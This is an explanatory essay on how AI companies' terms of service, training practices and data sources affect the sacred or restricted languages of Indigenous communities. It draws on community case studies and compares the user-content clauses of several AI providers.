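# AI Terms of Service and the Sacred or Restricted Languages of Indigenous Communities

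## How a community's language reaches an AI model

Terms of service are the contract a person accepts when opening an account with an online company. For an AI service such as ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, the contract sets out who owns the text a user types and what the company may do with it. Many Indigenous communities have their own rules about language. A community may hold some words, songs or even a whole language sacred, or reserve them for particular people, places, seasons or purposes. Restricted language is material covered by such rules. When someone types restricted language into an AI service, the company needs only the account holder's agreement, but that person may have no authority to agree under the community's rules.

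More than 476 million people, about 6.2 per cent of humanity, are Indigenous, and they speak many of the world's estimated 7,000 languages (United Nations, 2026). Communities differ in whether they restrict any of their language and in which parts they restrict.

In a hypothetical example of an ordinary problem, a language teacher has compiled a dictionary of 3,000 entries and wants a chatbot to turn it into lessons. Teachers use 2,600 of the entries with anyone who wants to learn. Another 360 are for community members only, and people use the last 40 only in ceremony. The 400 restricted entries, about 13 per cent of the total, are in the same file as the rest. Sorting a column may not be enough to separate them, because an open entry can include an example sentence or cross-reference that contains a restricted word. Somebody who knows the community's rules would have to read the whole file.

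### What training does to a text

A corpus is a collection of text or recordings in a language, such as a dictionary, a set of stories or a radio station's archive. AI companies assemble enormous ones. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts its datasets at trillions of tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word, or a comparable unit of sound or image) and acknowledges that some of the data may be under copyright. A dictionary would be a tiny fraction of that, but for a language with little else in writing, it could be much of what a model ever receives in that language.

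An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that uses them. Training means adjusting those numbers on a corpus. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions of the missing word are close to random. The training software adjusts the numbers slightly so that more likely words score higher, then repeats this over millions of sentences. Training on an entry from the example dictionary would slightly change a great many numbers, all of which other texts have changed too.

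Input is what a user gives an AI service, and output is what the service returns. Giving a chatbot an input does not in itself train a model, because the model's weights stay the same while the service computes the output. Training happens later, if at all, when the company adds stored conversations to a corpus and uses them to adjust a model's weights. The dictionary entries that the teacher enters to produce lessons may therefore never affect any model, or may be used to train the next one, and the teacher can't tell which from using the chatbot.

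A company can erase a stored conversation like any other record, and it can take a document out of a corpus it has not yet used for training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that after training, there is no way to find one document among the model's weights and remove it. When engineers speak of removal, they usually mean taking the document out of the corpus and training a new model from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget particular information, describes retraining as computationally infeasible in most cases. Some techniques reduce the expense by dividing the corpus into portions before training, but they are of little use for a model already in service.

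A company can also filter outputs to block a given word. Bogen and colleagues distinguish this suppression from removal and consider it imperfect, since the effects of the training remain in the weights. Removal does not guarantee much about outputs either, because a model can generalise from other texts to produce something close to one that was never in its corpus.

AI models can reproduce some of the text they were trained on, even though they don't store it as files. OpenAI says its models keep no copies of what they learned from, which is a fair description of how the numbers in a model work but too strong as a promise about what can come out. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got commercial chatbots of 2025 to reproduce some books almost word for word, though most of the books they tried yielded far less. Their results don't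 show how likely a model is to reproduce a small dictionary.

### Four routes into a model

OpenAI names three main sources for its models: the public internet, material from third parties, and what users, trainers and researchers provide. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the training data summaries that AI providers must publish in the European Union lists public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. For a community's language, it is more useful to sort the sources by who makes the decision.

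| Route | Who decides | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| A user types or uploads the material | The account holder, within the settings on offer | The AI company's terms of service |
| A company scrapes it from a website | The company, unless the website's owner has blocked it | The website's own terms and technical controls, and copyright law |
| An archive or publisher releases it | Whoever holds the collection or the copyright | The licence or contract for the release |
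| The community hands it over | The community's own decision-makers | The agreement they negotiate |

The AI company's terms of service apply only when the language arrives through a user. They bind the company and the account holder, but not the community. The teacher could upload the whole dictionary in seconds, and so could a student with photographs of its pages or a collector with no tie to the community, all under the same contract. Whether the company then trains on the file depends on the type of account and its settings. OpenAI, for example, lets users opt out.

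Much of the data for large models comes from scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, according to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). The paper, which compares public and practitioner opinion on AI development, names the web collection Common Crawl as a popular corpus and describes the legal position as still unclear. The company that scrapes decides what to take, but a website's owner can object in advance with a file called robots.txt, which asks automated visitors to keep away from some or all pages. OpenAI tells site owners that they can use this file to keep out its crawler, GPTBot. It also states that it does not knowingly collect from behind paywalls and that it filters out material such as hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information. Restricted language is not among its examples, and it is hard to see how an automatic filter would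 recognise it, because a word is restricted by a community's rule, which is seldom visible in the word itself.

Robots.txt is limited as a protection because whoever runs the website controls it, and in many cases that is not the community. *AI Reflections*, a teaching resource from the University of British Columbia, describes how researchers, governments and churches collected material from Indigenous peoples without consent, and how digitisation opened that material, much of it by then in print, to scraping. If a visiting linguist wrote down some of the 40 ceremonial words decades ago, and a university has since put the notebook online, the university decides whether a crawler may read it. On a United Nations panel about AI, a member of the governing council of the Sámi Parliament in Norway noted that many models draw on open sources, and asked for real influence over how others collect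 and use data about Sámi language and culture.

An archive or publisher can also release a collection deliberately, either to everyone or to one company under contract. The decision then lies with an institution that may be far removed from the speakers. In the best documented case of trouble with a publisher's collection, a company scraped the recordings. Pine (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, a joint paper with the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project, reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages in Canada using recordings scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, a publisher of audio Bibles. The scraping apparently breached the publisher's terms of use, and Meta released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose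 voices it had used. Even if the publisher had agreed, the speakers and their communities would have had no say. Pine therefore wants companies to explain how they obtain consent from copyright holders and, separately, from Indigenous communities. Pine also notes that large companies often publish models under open licences, which let anyone reuse them, so recordings taken once without consent can feed many later uses.

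The remaining route is an agreement with the community. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori to record themselves reading words and phrases, and built its speech tools from the recordings. It shares the data and tools only with people whose purposes fit Māori customs and values. The United Nations gives two more examples. In one, members of First Nations communities lead a project at the Canadian research institute Mila. In the other, Formosan-speaking communities in Taiwan contribute recordings to Common Voice, a speech collection run by Mozilla.

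A signed agreement is not necessarily a good one. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* reviews government and large-company projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut, and its subtitle refers to their "struggles with data sovereignty". Much depends on who signs, because a fluent and willing speaker may not have the community's mandate to share the material. One question Pine would ask technology companies is how they check that the speakers they work with have that mandate.

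Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. It is on the Commission's list but does not have a route of its own. OpenAI mentions multilingual examples and describes the method as useful where data is sparse, as it is for most Indigenous languages. A model that has learned some of a language through one of the four routes could therefore produce more text in it for training, with no further decision by anyone outside the company.

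The same entry can reach an AI model by several routes, and closing one leaves the others open. If the teacher's school has had the 2,600 open entries on its website for years, opting out of training in the chatbot's settings would protect them very little, because a crawler may have copied them long ago. But if no copy of the 40 ceremonial entries exists online, uploading the file could be the first time they are shared outside the community, so the teacher's choice of service and settings would matter a great deal.

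### Owning a text, licensing it and having authority over it

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using the word "ownership" for several different relationships. In law, owning a text usually means holding its copyright, the right to control copying. The teacher may well hold the copyright in the definitions and example sentences they wrote. When owners grant a licence, they permit someone else to do particular things with the text but keep the copyright. AI companies' terms generally let users keep whatever rights they had and give the company a licence.

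Authority to share a piece of language comes from the community's own rules about who may say it, teach it or pass it on. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop by Amber Craig, a Māori technologist who describes information as a living taonga, or treasure, with its own life force and genealogy. In her account, information can be tapu (sacred, and therefore restricted), and people look after it without owning it. UBC makes the related point that Indigenous communities hold data collectively, which copyright handles poorly.

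Copyright in a text and the community's authority to share it can belong to different people. A teacher can own the copyright in a dictionary without having the authority to show its 40 ceremonial entries to anyone, while an elder who has that authority may own nothing a court would recognise. When the copyright in a word list expires, copyright law lets anyone copy it, but the community's restriction still applies. A teacher who is asked "do you own this text?" can therefore tick the box truthfully and in good faith, yet give the company a licence that, in the community's view, the teacher had no authority to grant.

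Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data that comes from them or concerns them. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples counts language as part of this data and describes the right as the right to own, control, access and possess the data (*Right of Indigenous Peoples to data*, 2025). *Keywords of the Datafied State* (2024) describes it as a right to "govern the collection, ownership, and application" of datasets. Principles such as OCAP in Canada and the international CARE principles turn the claim into working rules. In the Expert Mechanism's view, only Indigenous peoples can exercise this sovereignty, but companies, governments and archives can adopt the governance that goes with it, for instance by requiring a community's approval for access to a corpus.

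For some material, the right decision may be to keep it off computers entirely. The United Nations article allows for this, arguing that AI systems must accept that communities will protect some knowledge, share some under their own protocols and leave some undigitised. The 360 members-only entries could fall under such a protocol, with access for people whom the community recognises. The 40 ceremonial entries raise the harder question of whether they should be on a computer at all. That question comes before any choice of chatbot, because the teacher has already typed them into a file.

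## Why some communities restrict their language, and what they object to

The teacher's 400 restricted entries follow only one of several patterns. Some peoples keep a whole language from outsiders or refuse to write it down. Others welcome learners but guard certain songs, ceremonies and names. A people may also regard its language as a shared treasure that nobody owns. Another may have no secrets to keep but object to AI companies because outsiders have taken its words before. A precaution that satisfies one community can therefore fail to address another's objection. Opting out of training, for example, does not help people whose rule is against writing their language down.

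### A whole language kept from outsiders or from writing

The Pueblos are Native American peoples, most of them in New Mexico, and each governs its own community. The Pueblo of Jemez, which has more than 3,900 members, is the only one whose people speak Towa. In *Redefining Education*, the Pueblo's testimony to a United States commission on Native children, Shendo (2024) attributed the lack of a written form to "the decision of our religious and traditional leadership" and expected the language to remain unwritten for some time. The linguist Victor Golla, quoted by the Endangered Languages Project, wrote in 2007 that traditional Pueblo law forbids writing the language or teaching it to outsiders. The purpose is to prevent exploitation, according to New Mexico History's *Jemez Pueblo*.

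Jemez still teaches Towa actively. Its tribal council converted the local preschool to full immersion, and a 2015 foundation grant extended the programme to six-month-old babies. Ordinary school tests are impossible in an unwritten language, so the Pueblo and its local schools developed their own assessment, in use since the 2019/20 school year. Golla reported that nearly all of the roughly 3,000 people at Jemez spoke the language, including most children.

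The Pueblo's rule does not cover everything outside the Pueblo, and Towa has a corpus even though it has no written form. The American Philosophical Society's *Towa (Jemez) language recordings* consist of more than 21 hours of words and sentences that linguists recorded in Colorado in 1989 with the help of a speaker from Jemez. The society has digitised the tapes, and people elsewhere can listen to them for free with a login and password.

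Another Pueblo tried writing its language and then gave it up. Erin Debenport, an anthropologist and linguist who worked in the community's language programme, describes this in *Fixing the Books* (SAR Press, 2015). Debenport calls the community San Ramón, after the Catholic patron saint of secrecy, and invented the name Keiwa for its language. San Ramón has about 500 people and some thirty fluent speakers, all over 65. In 2003 the language programme settled on a spelling and began a dictionary, using a word list that missionaries had compiled at a neighbouring pueblo in the 1970s. Most of the list's example sentences came from a translation of the New Testament. The committee of speakers rejected most of them and wrote new ones, because they wanted a dictionary that could "teach people how to be San Ramón".

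Those new sentences caused the difficulty because many contained information that Debenport sensed or was told was secret. People at the pueblo worried that cultural knowledge would reach the wrong readers, and that writing would standardise the language and damage the religious system. They believe the health of that system depends on careful treatment of secret knowledge, which includes the ability to speak Keiwa. San Ramón eventually went back to teaching only by speech. Debenport agreed with tribal members to publish no Keiwa words, so the book analyses the texts in English translation. The example sentences in the teacher's file carry the same risk of revealing secrets.

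### Secret and sacred material in a language that others may learn

In Australia, libraries and archives deal mostly with rules about particular material. NSLA's *ATSILIRN Protocol 6*, guidance for libraries that hold Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander collections, gives two examples: descriptions of ceremonies that only initiated members of a community may see, and material that is "women's business". Some of this material is in collections because the people researchers recorded did not know an institution would make the recordings public.

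The national archive for such material is the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS). Its *Access and Use Policy* (2018) reports that about a quarter of its unpublished sound and film recordings were under some restriction in 2014, often because the content was secret, sacred or personal. The figure for manuscripts was just over 10 per cent. These figures are a rough guide to how much is sacred, because some depositors closed their material without giving a reason, while others did not know what was on their tapes and so flagged nothing. Whether someone may hear a recording can depend on who they are, so wherever possible men process restricted men's material, women process restricted women's material, and staff listen through headphones or in enclosed booths.

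These restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Parliament passed the institute's governing act when very few of its clients were Indigenous, and strictly following depositors' conditions has sometimes kept Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people from records of their own families. The institute now lets people with a relevant connection apply to hear sensitive material even when nobody can reach the depositor.

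Names of the dead are harder to manage in a file because the need for care begins with a death. The Far West Languages Centre's *Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expression* explains that the centre publishes notices to warn readers who may be distressed by seeing names and images or hearing voices. If the teacher used a neighbour's name in an example sentence, an open entry may need a warning or a change after the neighbour dies. A model trained on the old version would not reflect that change.

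### A language held in common as a treasure

There is no general ban on learning or writing te reo Māori, the Māori language of New Zealand. Many Māori regard it as a taonga (treasure) that people look after together. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025), the Māori computer scientist Kevin Shedlock says that learning is open to all but calls individual ownership of data "a very Pākehā" idea, meaning one from New Zealanders of European descent. Information about a family, a subtribe or a tribe belongs to many people at once. New Zealand has more than 100 tribes, each with its own dialect and knowledge, so the Māori language has no single body of material and no single keeper.

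Shedlock is concerned with who vouches for the knowledge and who governs its use, and much less with secrecy. A Māori speaker may be happy to teach a proverb to a foreign visitor and still object when a foreign company puts the same proverb into a product. Te Hiku Media, whose licence a later section discusses, built its speech tools around that distinction.

### A language that outsiders have taken before

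The audio Bibles that Meta scraped for its speech systems were published for people to hear, so the objection to the scraping doesn't depend on the content being secret. Pine notes that Meta's own researchers reported consulting no Indigenous communities or speakers before building and releasing the systems, and describes a "smash-and-grab" approach to data that belongs to a longer history of theft.

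That history includes linguists and missionaries as well as companies. One Indigenous respondent in a 2023 interview study, described below, was wary of academic institutions because recordings of the respondent's language belonged to academics and libraries and were hard for the community to get. To people with that experience, a request for data resembles an earlier one that went badly, even if they are open with their language. Access to the recordings, credit, and a say over further use might answer their complaint, but a promise to respect secret material would not.

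### What speakers answered when researchers asked

Published statements come mostly from leaders, scholars and campaigners. In *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023) surveyed 22 language activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples in the Americas, including the Aymara, Maya, Mixe, Nahua, Quechua and Zapotec. The researchers found them through project websites, social media and personal contacts. All but one of the respondents completed the 12-question survey in Spanish. Two, a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist, also gave longer interviews.

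| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Whether the community restricts sharing its language with outsiders | 77.3% reported no restriction |
| Who should own the data for a translation system | 29.4% a community body, 20.6% the speakers who made the translations, 17% the research group; many also wanted the data to be public |
| Topics suited to machine translation | Everyday talk 15 people; science and education, culture and traditions, and medicine and health 14 each |
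| Whether to release a system that translates poorly | Slightly more than half in favour, so that people could help correct it; 45.5% against |
| Who should take part in a project | Most wanted community members included; one answer required official permission |

The 77.3 per cent is 17 of 22 respondents. The researchers reached the respondents online, and most were activists, teachers or leaders. Mager and colleagues warn against generalising from this result to all Indigenous peoples, or even to the respondents' own communities. The question also asked about the language as a whole, so someone whose community teaches the language freely but guards its healing songs could truthfully report no restriction.

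Asked in an open question which topics nobody should machine-translate, most respondents named none. Religion was the next most common answer, with responses such as "Anything ceremonial" and "Sacred songs, like those of a healer". A few respondents worried about privacy rather than the sacred. Some communities hold assemblies in their own language partly so that outsiders cannot follow their decisions, and a good translation system would end that privacy.

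The study dates from 2023 and concerned translation systems, so its respondents were not judging the terms of a general chatbot. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto et al., 2025), a larger and newer survey, covered native speakers across Indonesia, which has more than 700 local languages. Respondents ranked translation and finding information as the most pressing needs and were enthusiastic about better tools, but they had concerns about privacy, bias and the use of public data for training. The survey did not single out Indigenous peoples.

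For *'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'* (2026), Carlson and Worrell asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia about AI in general. Their project, *Relational Futures*, combined an online survey of 36 people with yarning circles, a form of group conversation, involving 22. Participants had limited trust in AI, and many were willing to refuse it. The 2023 study may have found more enthusiasm because it took place in a different country or asked different questions. For example, someone can want an AI translator at a clinic and still distrust a welfare office's automated decisions.

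### The objections

Some communities object to their words being taken out of their setting. The Aboriginal Languages Trust's *Working with Aboriginal Language Custodians* explains that people who share a language also share stories, songs, ceremony and knowledge of Country, the land to which a people belongs. Shedlock argues that meaning shifts when nobody in the community has vouched for what is passed on. Kasosi's *Indigenous Peoples and AI* (2025) gives a visual example from Kenya, where a government department used AI-generated images to represent Maasai culture in 2024. The images showed men wearing a neck ornament reserved for women.

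Evidence cannot settle whether a ceremonial word loses its power, or has its power misused, when a stranger reads it on a screen, so outsiders can either accept the community's judgement or not. The practical part of the argument is easier to test and largely holds. People can use a general chatbot without anyone establishing whether they are initiated, or whether they are a child, a man or a woman. The same is true of a printed book, so the problem is older than AI, but a chatbot can also put the word into new sentences that no keeper of the ceremony has heard. This objection is serious for the 40 ceremonial entries, but for the 2,600 that the teacher already gives to anyone, it is mostly a reason to take care with the example sentences.

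**No individual may give the words away.** A man at San Ramón showed Debenport a book of paintings of ceremonies from another pueblo, with written words from the language among the images. The anthropologist Elsie Clews Parsons had apparently bought the paintings from a man who was recently out on parole and had little money. "The artist's family still catches hell for this," Debenport's colleague remarked. The man sold willingly, yet decades later people still regarded the sale as a wrong against the community. An account holder who accepts an AI company's terms is in the seller's position, but may not realise that a transfer is taking place.

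The strength of this objection depends on the community's own rule. It is decisive at Jemez, where religious and traditional leaders decide. But hardly any of the 22 respondents in 2023 thought a project needed official permission, and about a fifth of the answers on ownership favoured the individual speakers. If no single member can give a shared language away, no single member can veto its use for everyone else either, so somebody has to find out what the community as a whole has decided.

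**Training cannot be undone.** This premise is sound, since nobody can locate and remove one dictionary from a model's weights. It matters because communities change their minds. AIATSIS warns that sensitivities shift over time and that depositors often cannot speak for a community in the long term. San Ramón wrote its language down for some years and then went back to speech, which it could do because the written texts had stayed inside the community. If the dictionary had gone into a model's training data in 2010, the later decision would have come too late to remove it.

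A community that refuses to share its language with an AI company can agree later, but it cannot undo an agreement, which is a good reason to refuse when in doubt. Waiting to record the language carries its own risk. A pueblo with thirty fluent speakers, all over 65, may have few left to record in ten years. It can record them now, keep the recordings within the community, and decide later whether to share them with an AI company.

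**Companies sell the language back to its speakers.** This objection is part of a wider argument about data colonialism. Hill reports that Amber Craig's workshop compared today's AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, the principle by which European powers claimed lands where other peoples already lived. Surveyors mapped Māori land, others took it, and its value left the community. Craig sees the same sequence in data. Companies collect it, make money from it offshore, and "will then sell it back to our own people" as answers about their own knowledge and ancestry. Kasosi, who is Maasai, calls it colonial to extract and monetise Indigenous knowledge without free, prior and informed consent, meaning a people's agreement, given in advance, without pressure and with full information. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a paper on work with educators in Hawaiʻi, also criticises the failure to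 return any benefit to the community.

The comparison with land is weaker for a dictionary, because speakers still have theirs after a company copies it, though they lose control over the copy and any income from it. It fits recordings better, because a tape in a distant archive may be the only copy. Craig's claim about selling was also a prediction, and a language with few speakers is a poor market. A company may gain more from advertising that it supports hundreds of languages than from subscriptions in any one of them.

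The argument is strongest where a company took material without asking and the community must pay for a tool made from it or accept terms to use it. It does not fit every project. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* identifies commendable practices as well as ethical pitfalls. Kasosi's complaint is about missing consent, so a fair agreement could resolve it, but no payment or contract would satisfy a religious rule against writing.

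**False or offensive output.** Pine gives two examples of the harm. United States emergency services sent out garbled disaster information in Alaska Native languages, apparently produced by an AI translator. Sellers on Amazon have offered vocabulary books for Indigenous languages full of invented material and credited to nonexistent authors. Amazon removed one, for Plains Cree, after the broadcaster APTN contacted the company. An English speaker would spot a nonsense phrasebook at once, but a beginner in a language with thirty elderly speakers may have nobody nearby to ask.

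Errors of this kind can become part of the language. The Goldfields Aboriginal Language Centre's *Protecting Language through Orthography* (2025), from Western Australia, explains that people who learn an Aboriginal language from writing rely on spelling for pronunciation, so a bad spelling passes into schools, signs and AI datasets. Once enough learners use the distorted form, it may seem normal. Several of the 2023 respondents feared that poor machine translation would have the same effect.

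Keeping a dictionary out of AI systems does not prevent this harm. A model with very little data in a language can still produce confident nonsense in it, and more accurate material might improve the output. The objection therefore supports withholding material only if the community believes that no output is better than slightly improved output. It supports having fluent speakers check a tool before its release, and the freedom to reject it, much more strongly. Pine knows of almost no AI technology that currently works as well in any Indigenous language as in English, and accuses companies of demonstrating their tools in English without telling communities about this gap.

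Pine also reports a concern that AI tools could imitate community members without their consent, especially those who have died. Software trained on recordings of someone's voice can produce sentences that the person never spoke. Where hearing a genuine recording of a dead relative already causes distress, an imitation also attributes false words to that person. Pine names no particular case, so this remains a fear about a possible use of the technology. It still deserves weight because old recordings of fluent elders are among the best material a small language has for building a synthetic voice.

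Carlson and Worrell showed participants a related idea, an imagined "AI Elder" that could advise on culture. The participants rejected it and asked whom such an Elder would speak for and answer to, since people trust Elders for their relationships and obligations as much as for their knowledge. That objection would remain even if the voice were perfect and the family had agreed. Other families and peoples may feel differently about hearing a grandparent's voice, and only they can say whether they do.

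### The case for using the tools

Some of the people closest to restricted material want AI to help them with it. Francis Woolagoodja is a Traditional Owner in the Kimberley region of Western Australia, which means he belongs to a group with rights and duties towards its land under Aboriginal law. His grandfather, a Wororra lawman, worked for decades with anthropologists, linguists and filmmakers, and the records are now in institutions thousands of kilometres away. *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge* (Vaughan and Woolagoodja, 2026) describes using Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, to decipher handwriting in old field notebooks, compare family trees across sources and organise hundreds of scanned pages, which took hours instead of the usual months.

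They also restricted the chatbot to sources they had chosen and asked it questions about Wororra culture in plain language. They argue that conversation suits an oral tradition better than a library shelf does. They nevertheless largely agree with critics of general-purpose AI, which they say presents guesses as facts and does not account for the way access to knowledge can depend on gender, age or ceremonial authority. They are now developing a closed system under community governance. In the first stage of their work, however, they put field notebooks through a commercial service, so the account's terms mattered just as they would for the teacher.

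Staying out of language technology also has disadvantages. Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025) studied the creoles and local forms of English that many Indigenous Australians speak, and found that poor support in language technology makes it harder for them to take part in civic and economic life. In the University of Western Australia's *'We gotta act white'*, a 49-year-old woman describes unsuccessfully asking a device for a popular song by an Aboriginal artist with the Nyungar word "bindi bindi" (butterfly) in its title. The researchers attribute such failures to training data that leaves out Aboriginal ways of speaking. Despite the distrust among Carlson and Worrell's participants, one named being left behind as the biggest concern.

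This is good evidence for including everyday speech, with the speakers' agreement. It has little bearing on ceremonial language, which a voice assistant doesn't need to recognise to book a doctor's appointment. Learners may have a better claim. In *Erin Debenport on her new book, Fixing the Books* (Ward 2017), Debenport describes Ysleta del Sur Pueblo in Texas, where Southern Tiwa was largely lost and several adults have since become advanced speakers. People in that position have few native speakers to practise with, and a reliable tool could matter more to them than to a child in the Jemez immersion programme. Jemez shows that a language can pass between generations without writing or software, but it already had a community of fluent parents and grandparents, which San Ramón lacked.

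Others reject restriction in principle. "No one has the right to restrict the spread of the language," one of the 2023 respondents wrote. A language exists because generations of people used it, including many who moved away or married out, and it is hard to see what would entitle the present leaders to shut any of them out. Events at San Ramón lend this argument some support. Its tribal council changed the membership rules in 2000 and again in 2007, and removed many people from the rolls. One man, adopted by a San Ramón couple, lost his membership because he was white, although he speaks Keiwa and takes part in ceremonies. If access to the 360 members-only entries in the teacher's dictionary depended on a membership list like San Ramón's, it would exclude some of the people who had kept the language alive.

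But even if nobody owns a language, that leaves open who should look after it, and gives an AI company no better claim to a recording than anyone else has. Craig also denies that people own such knowledge, and concludes that they must guard it. The respondent's principle is a strong argument against stopping a grandchild, an adopted son or a neighbour from learning to speak, but a much weaker one for letting a single account holder pass 40 ceremonial words to a company that none of the other speakers chose.

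## Who owns the text a user types in

When an account holder sends 40 ceremonial words to an AI company, the only agreement covering the transfer is the one that person accepted when opening the account. Individuals accept the company's consumer terms, while organisations and developers sign separate business terms.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) on 8 October 2025. Google's terms for US users (2026) date from 30 July 2026 and apply across its services. ElevenLabs (2026), which generates synthetic speech and copies voices, is a useful comparison for recordings. Its terms for users outside Europe date from 9 October 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, found OpenAI's text unchanged on 21 October 2026 and the same effective dates on Anthropic's and Google's.

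A teacher may not be under the consumer terms. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) form a separate contract for schoolteachers and university teachers who use ChatGPT for Teachers. If a teacher signs up with a school email address, OpenAI may move the account into the school's business account after giving notice, and the school's administrator can then open its contents. Anthropic has a similar clause. An administrator with no connection to the community might therefore be able to read the 400 restricted entries, regardless of who owns the text.

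### The user keeps the input

Under OpenAI's terms, users keep their ownership rights in what they type, "as between you and OpenAI". Anthropic's and ElevenLabs's terms also use "as between". Lawyers use this phrase to settle a matter between two parties without affecting anyone else's rights, so these terms don't override a third party's claim to the text.

Users keep only the rights they already had. Anthropic's wording is "any right, title, and interest that you have", and Google likewise refers to any intellectual property rights the user has. In the example dictionary, the teacher keeps the copyright in what they wrote but gains none in the sentences a committee of speakers wrote. The clause does not change the community's authority over the 40 ceremonial entries.

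By itself, the ownership clause neither takes rights from the community nor gives it any. Google's terms state that they "don't create any legal rights for other people or organisations". Contracts can give rights to outsiders when the drafters want them to. OpenAI's terms allow the company's affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors to rely on its limits on liability, although none of them accepted the terms with the user. The contract gives no comparable right to a community whose language is in the file.

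The user gives the company permission to use the text. Google's licence allows it to store, reproduce and modify the user's content, and to make new works from it, such as translations. The licence is worldwide and free of charge, and the user can still license the same content to others. Google may use the content to operate and improve its services and to develop new ones, and the licence lasts as long as intellectual property rights protect the content. OpenAI has no separate licence clause, but says it may use content to provide, maintain, develop and improve its services, which can include training its models unless the user opts out.

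ElevenLabs takes a much broader licence. Suppose the teacher uploads an old tape of an elder reading dictionary entries, to make a clear voice for lessons. As between the teacher and ElevenLabs, the teacher keeps all rights in the recording. But ElevenLabs receives a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use it to provide and improve its services and develop new products, and can pass that licence on through several layers of other companies. The licence also covers the voice itself, though the company promises not to sell a voice on its own without permission. The elder's family has no part in the upload, the licence or the later choices open to the user, who can delete a voice model made from the tape and opt out of training. Opting out does not affect earlier uses or anything that came out of them.

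### The company hands over the output

OpenAI transfers to the user all its rights in the output, "if any". It may have none to transfer, because machine-written text may not be protected by copyright. Anthropic also includes "if any" and makes the transfer depend on the user's compliance with its terms. Google says in its general terms and in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which cover developers, that it won't claim ownership of what its services generate.

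If the chatbot turns the dictionary into 30 lessons, the teacher owns the lessons as far as OpenAI is concerned. Most users would want this, but it also means that under this contract the teacher alone owns a lesson built around a members-only sentence, and could publish or sell it. OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output, which its assignment of rights to the teacher does not cover. A stranger who asks for lessons in the same language could get something close to the teacher's and own it on the same terms.

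Ownership depends on the type of account. Under Anthropic's terms for schools, the customer keeps its inputs and owns its outputs, and Anthropic disclaims any rights it receives in either. The customer is the school or district, so the lessons would belong to the institution, not the teacher who made them. The community's language programme would own them only if it had opened the account itself.

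### The user promises to have every permission

In the most important clause for a community, people who accept OpenAI's terms "represent and warrant" that they have "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed to provide Input to our Services". Many users will take this for a formality, but they are stating it as a fact and promising that it is true. If it is false, they have broken the contract.

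The other companies ask for much the same thing in different strengths:

| Company | What the user undertakes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | To have all rights, licences and permissions needed to provide the input |
| Anthropic | To have those necessary for the company to process the input and provide the service, and to break no law by submitting it |
| Google | Google asks the user to make sure they have the necessary rights and that the content is lawful |
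| ElevenLabs | To have all rights needed to grant its licence, and that use of the content will violate nobody's rights and injure nobody |

The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* replaced "represent and warrant" with "you must ensure" for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, but they still have the same thing to check.

Applied to the example dictionary, the clause has two possible meanings, depending on which permissions count as "needed". If they include the community's consent, the teacher who uploads all 3,000 entries has promised that people with the authority to release the 40 ceremonial words have done so. That is untrue, and only those people could have made it true. If a permission is needed only when some law requires it, a teacher who owns the copyright may have kept the promise in a country whose law gives no force to the community's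 rule.

Neither reading helps the community much. Under the broad one, the teacher breaches a contract with OpenAI, but only OpenAI can act on the breach, and it is free to ignore it. Under the narrow one, the community's rule is not part of the contract. ElevenLabs's terms go furthest, because users promise that the company's use of their content will not "cause injury to any person or entity". A community could argue that hearing a ceremonial recording in a product is an injury, but users make that promise to ElevenLabs, not to the community.

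Even for the 2,600 open entries, the teacher's promise is based on a guess, because a community that agreed to teaching may never have discussed commercial products.

### Why the company processes it anyway

Under an old legal maxim, nobody can give what they do not have. A tenant can't sell the house, even to a buyer who sincerely believes the tenant owns it. A licence from the teacher therefore carries only the teacher's own permission. If the 40 words needed the consent of ceremonial leaders before the upload, they still need it afterwards.

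The software processes the text no matter who owns it. When the teacher uploads the file, nobody at the company compares it with a list of restricted words, and most communities would not want such a list to exist. ElevenLabs expressly disclaims any duty to monitor or review what users submit. Instead of checking, the company relies on the user's warranty, which costs it nothing and makes the user answerable for the result.

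Google explains its licence by saying, "We need your permission if your intellectual property rights restrict our use". Where no such right restricts the use, Google needs no licence. A single word is rarely anyone's intellectual property, and a rule that only initiated men may hear it is not a copyright rule. Google's reasoning would therefore lead it to conclude that it needs nobody's permission to use some of the most sensitive entries in the dictionary. Whether the community has its own claim under copyright or the law of confidence depends on law outside the contract.

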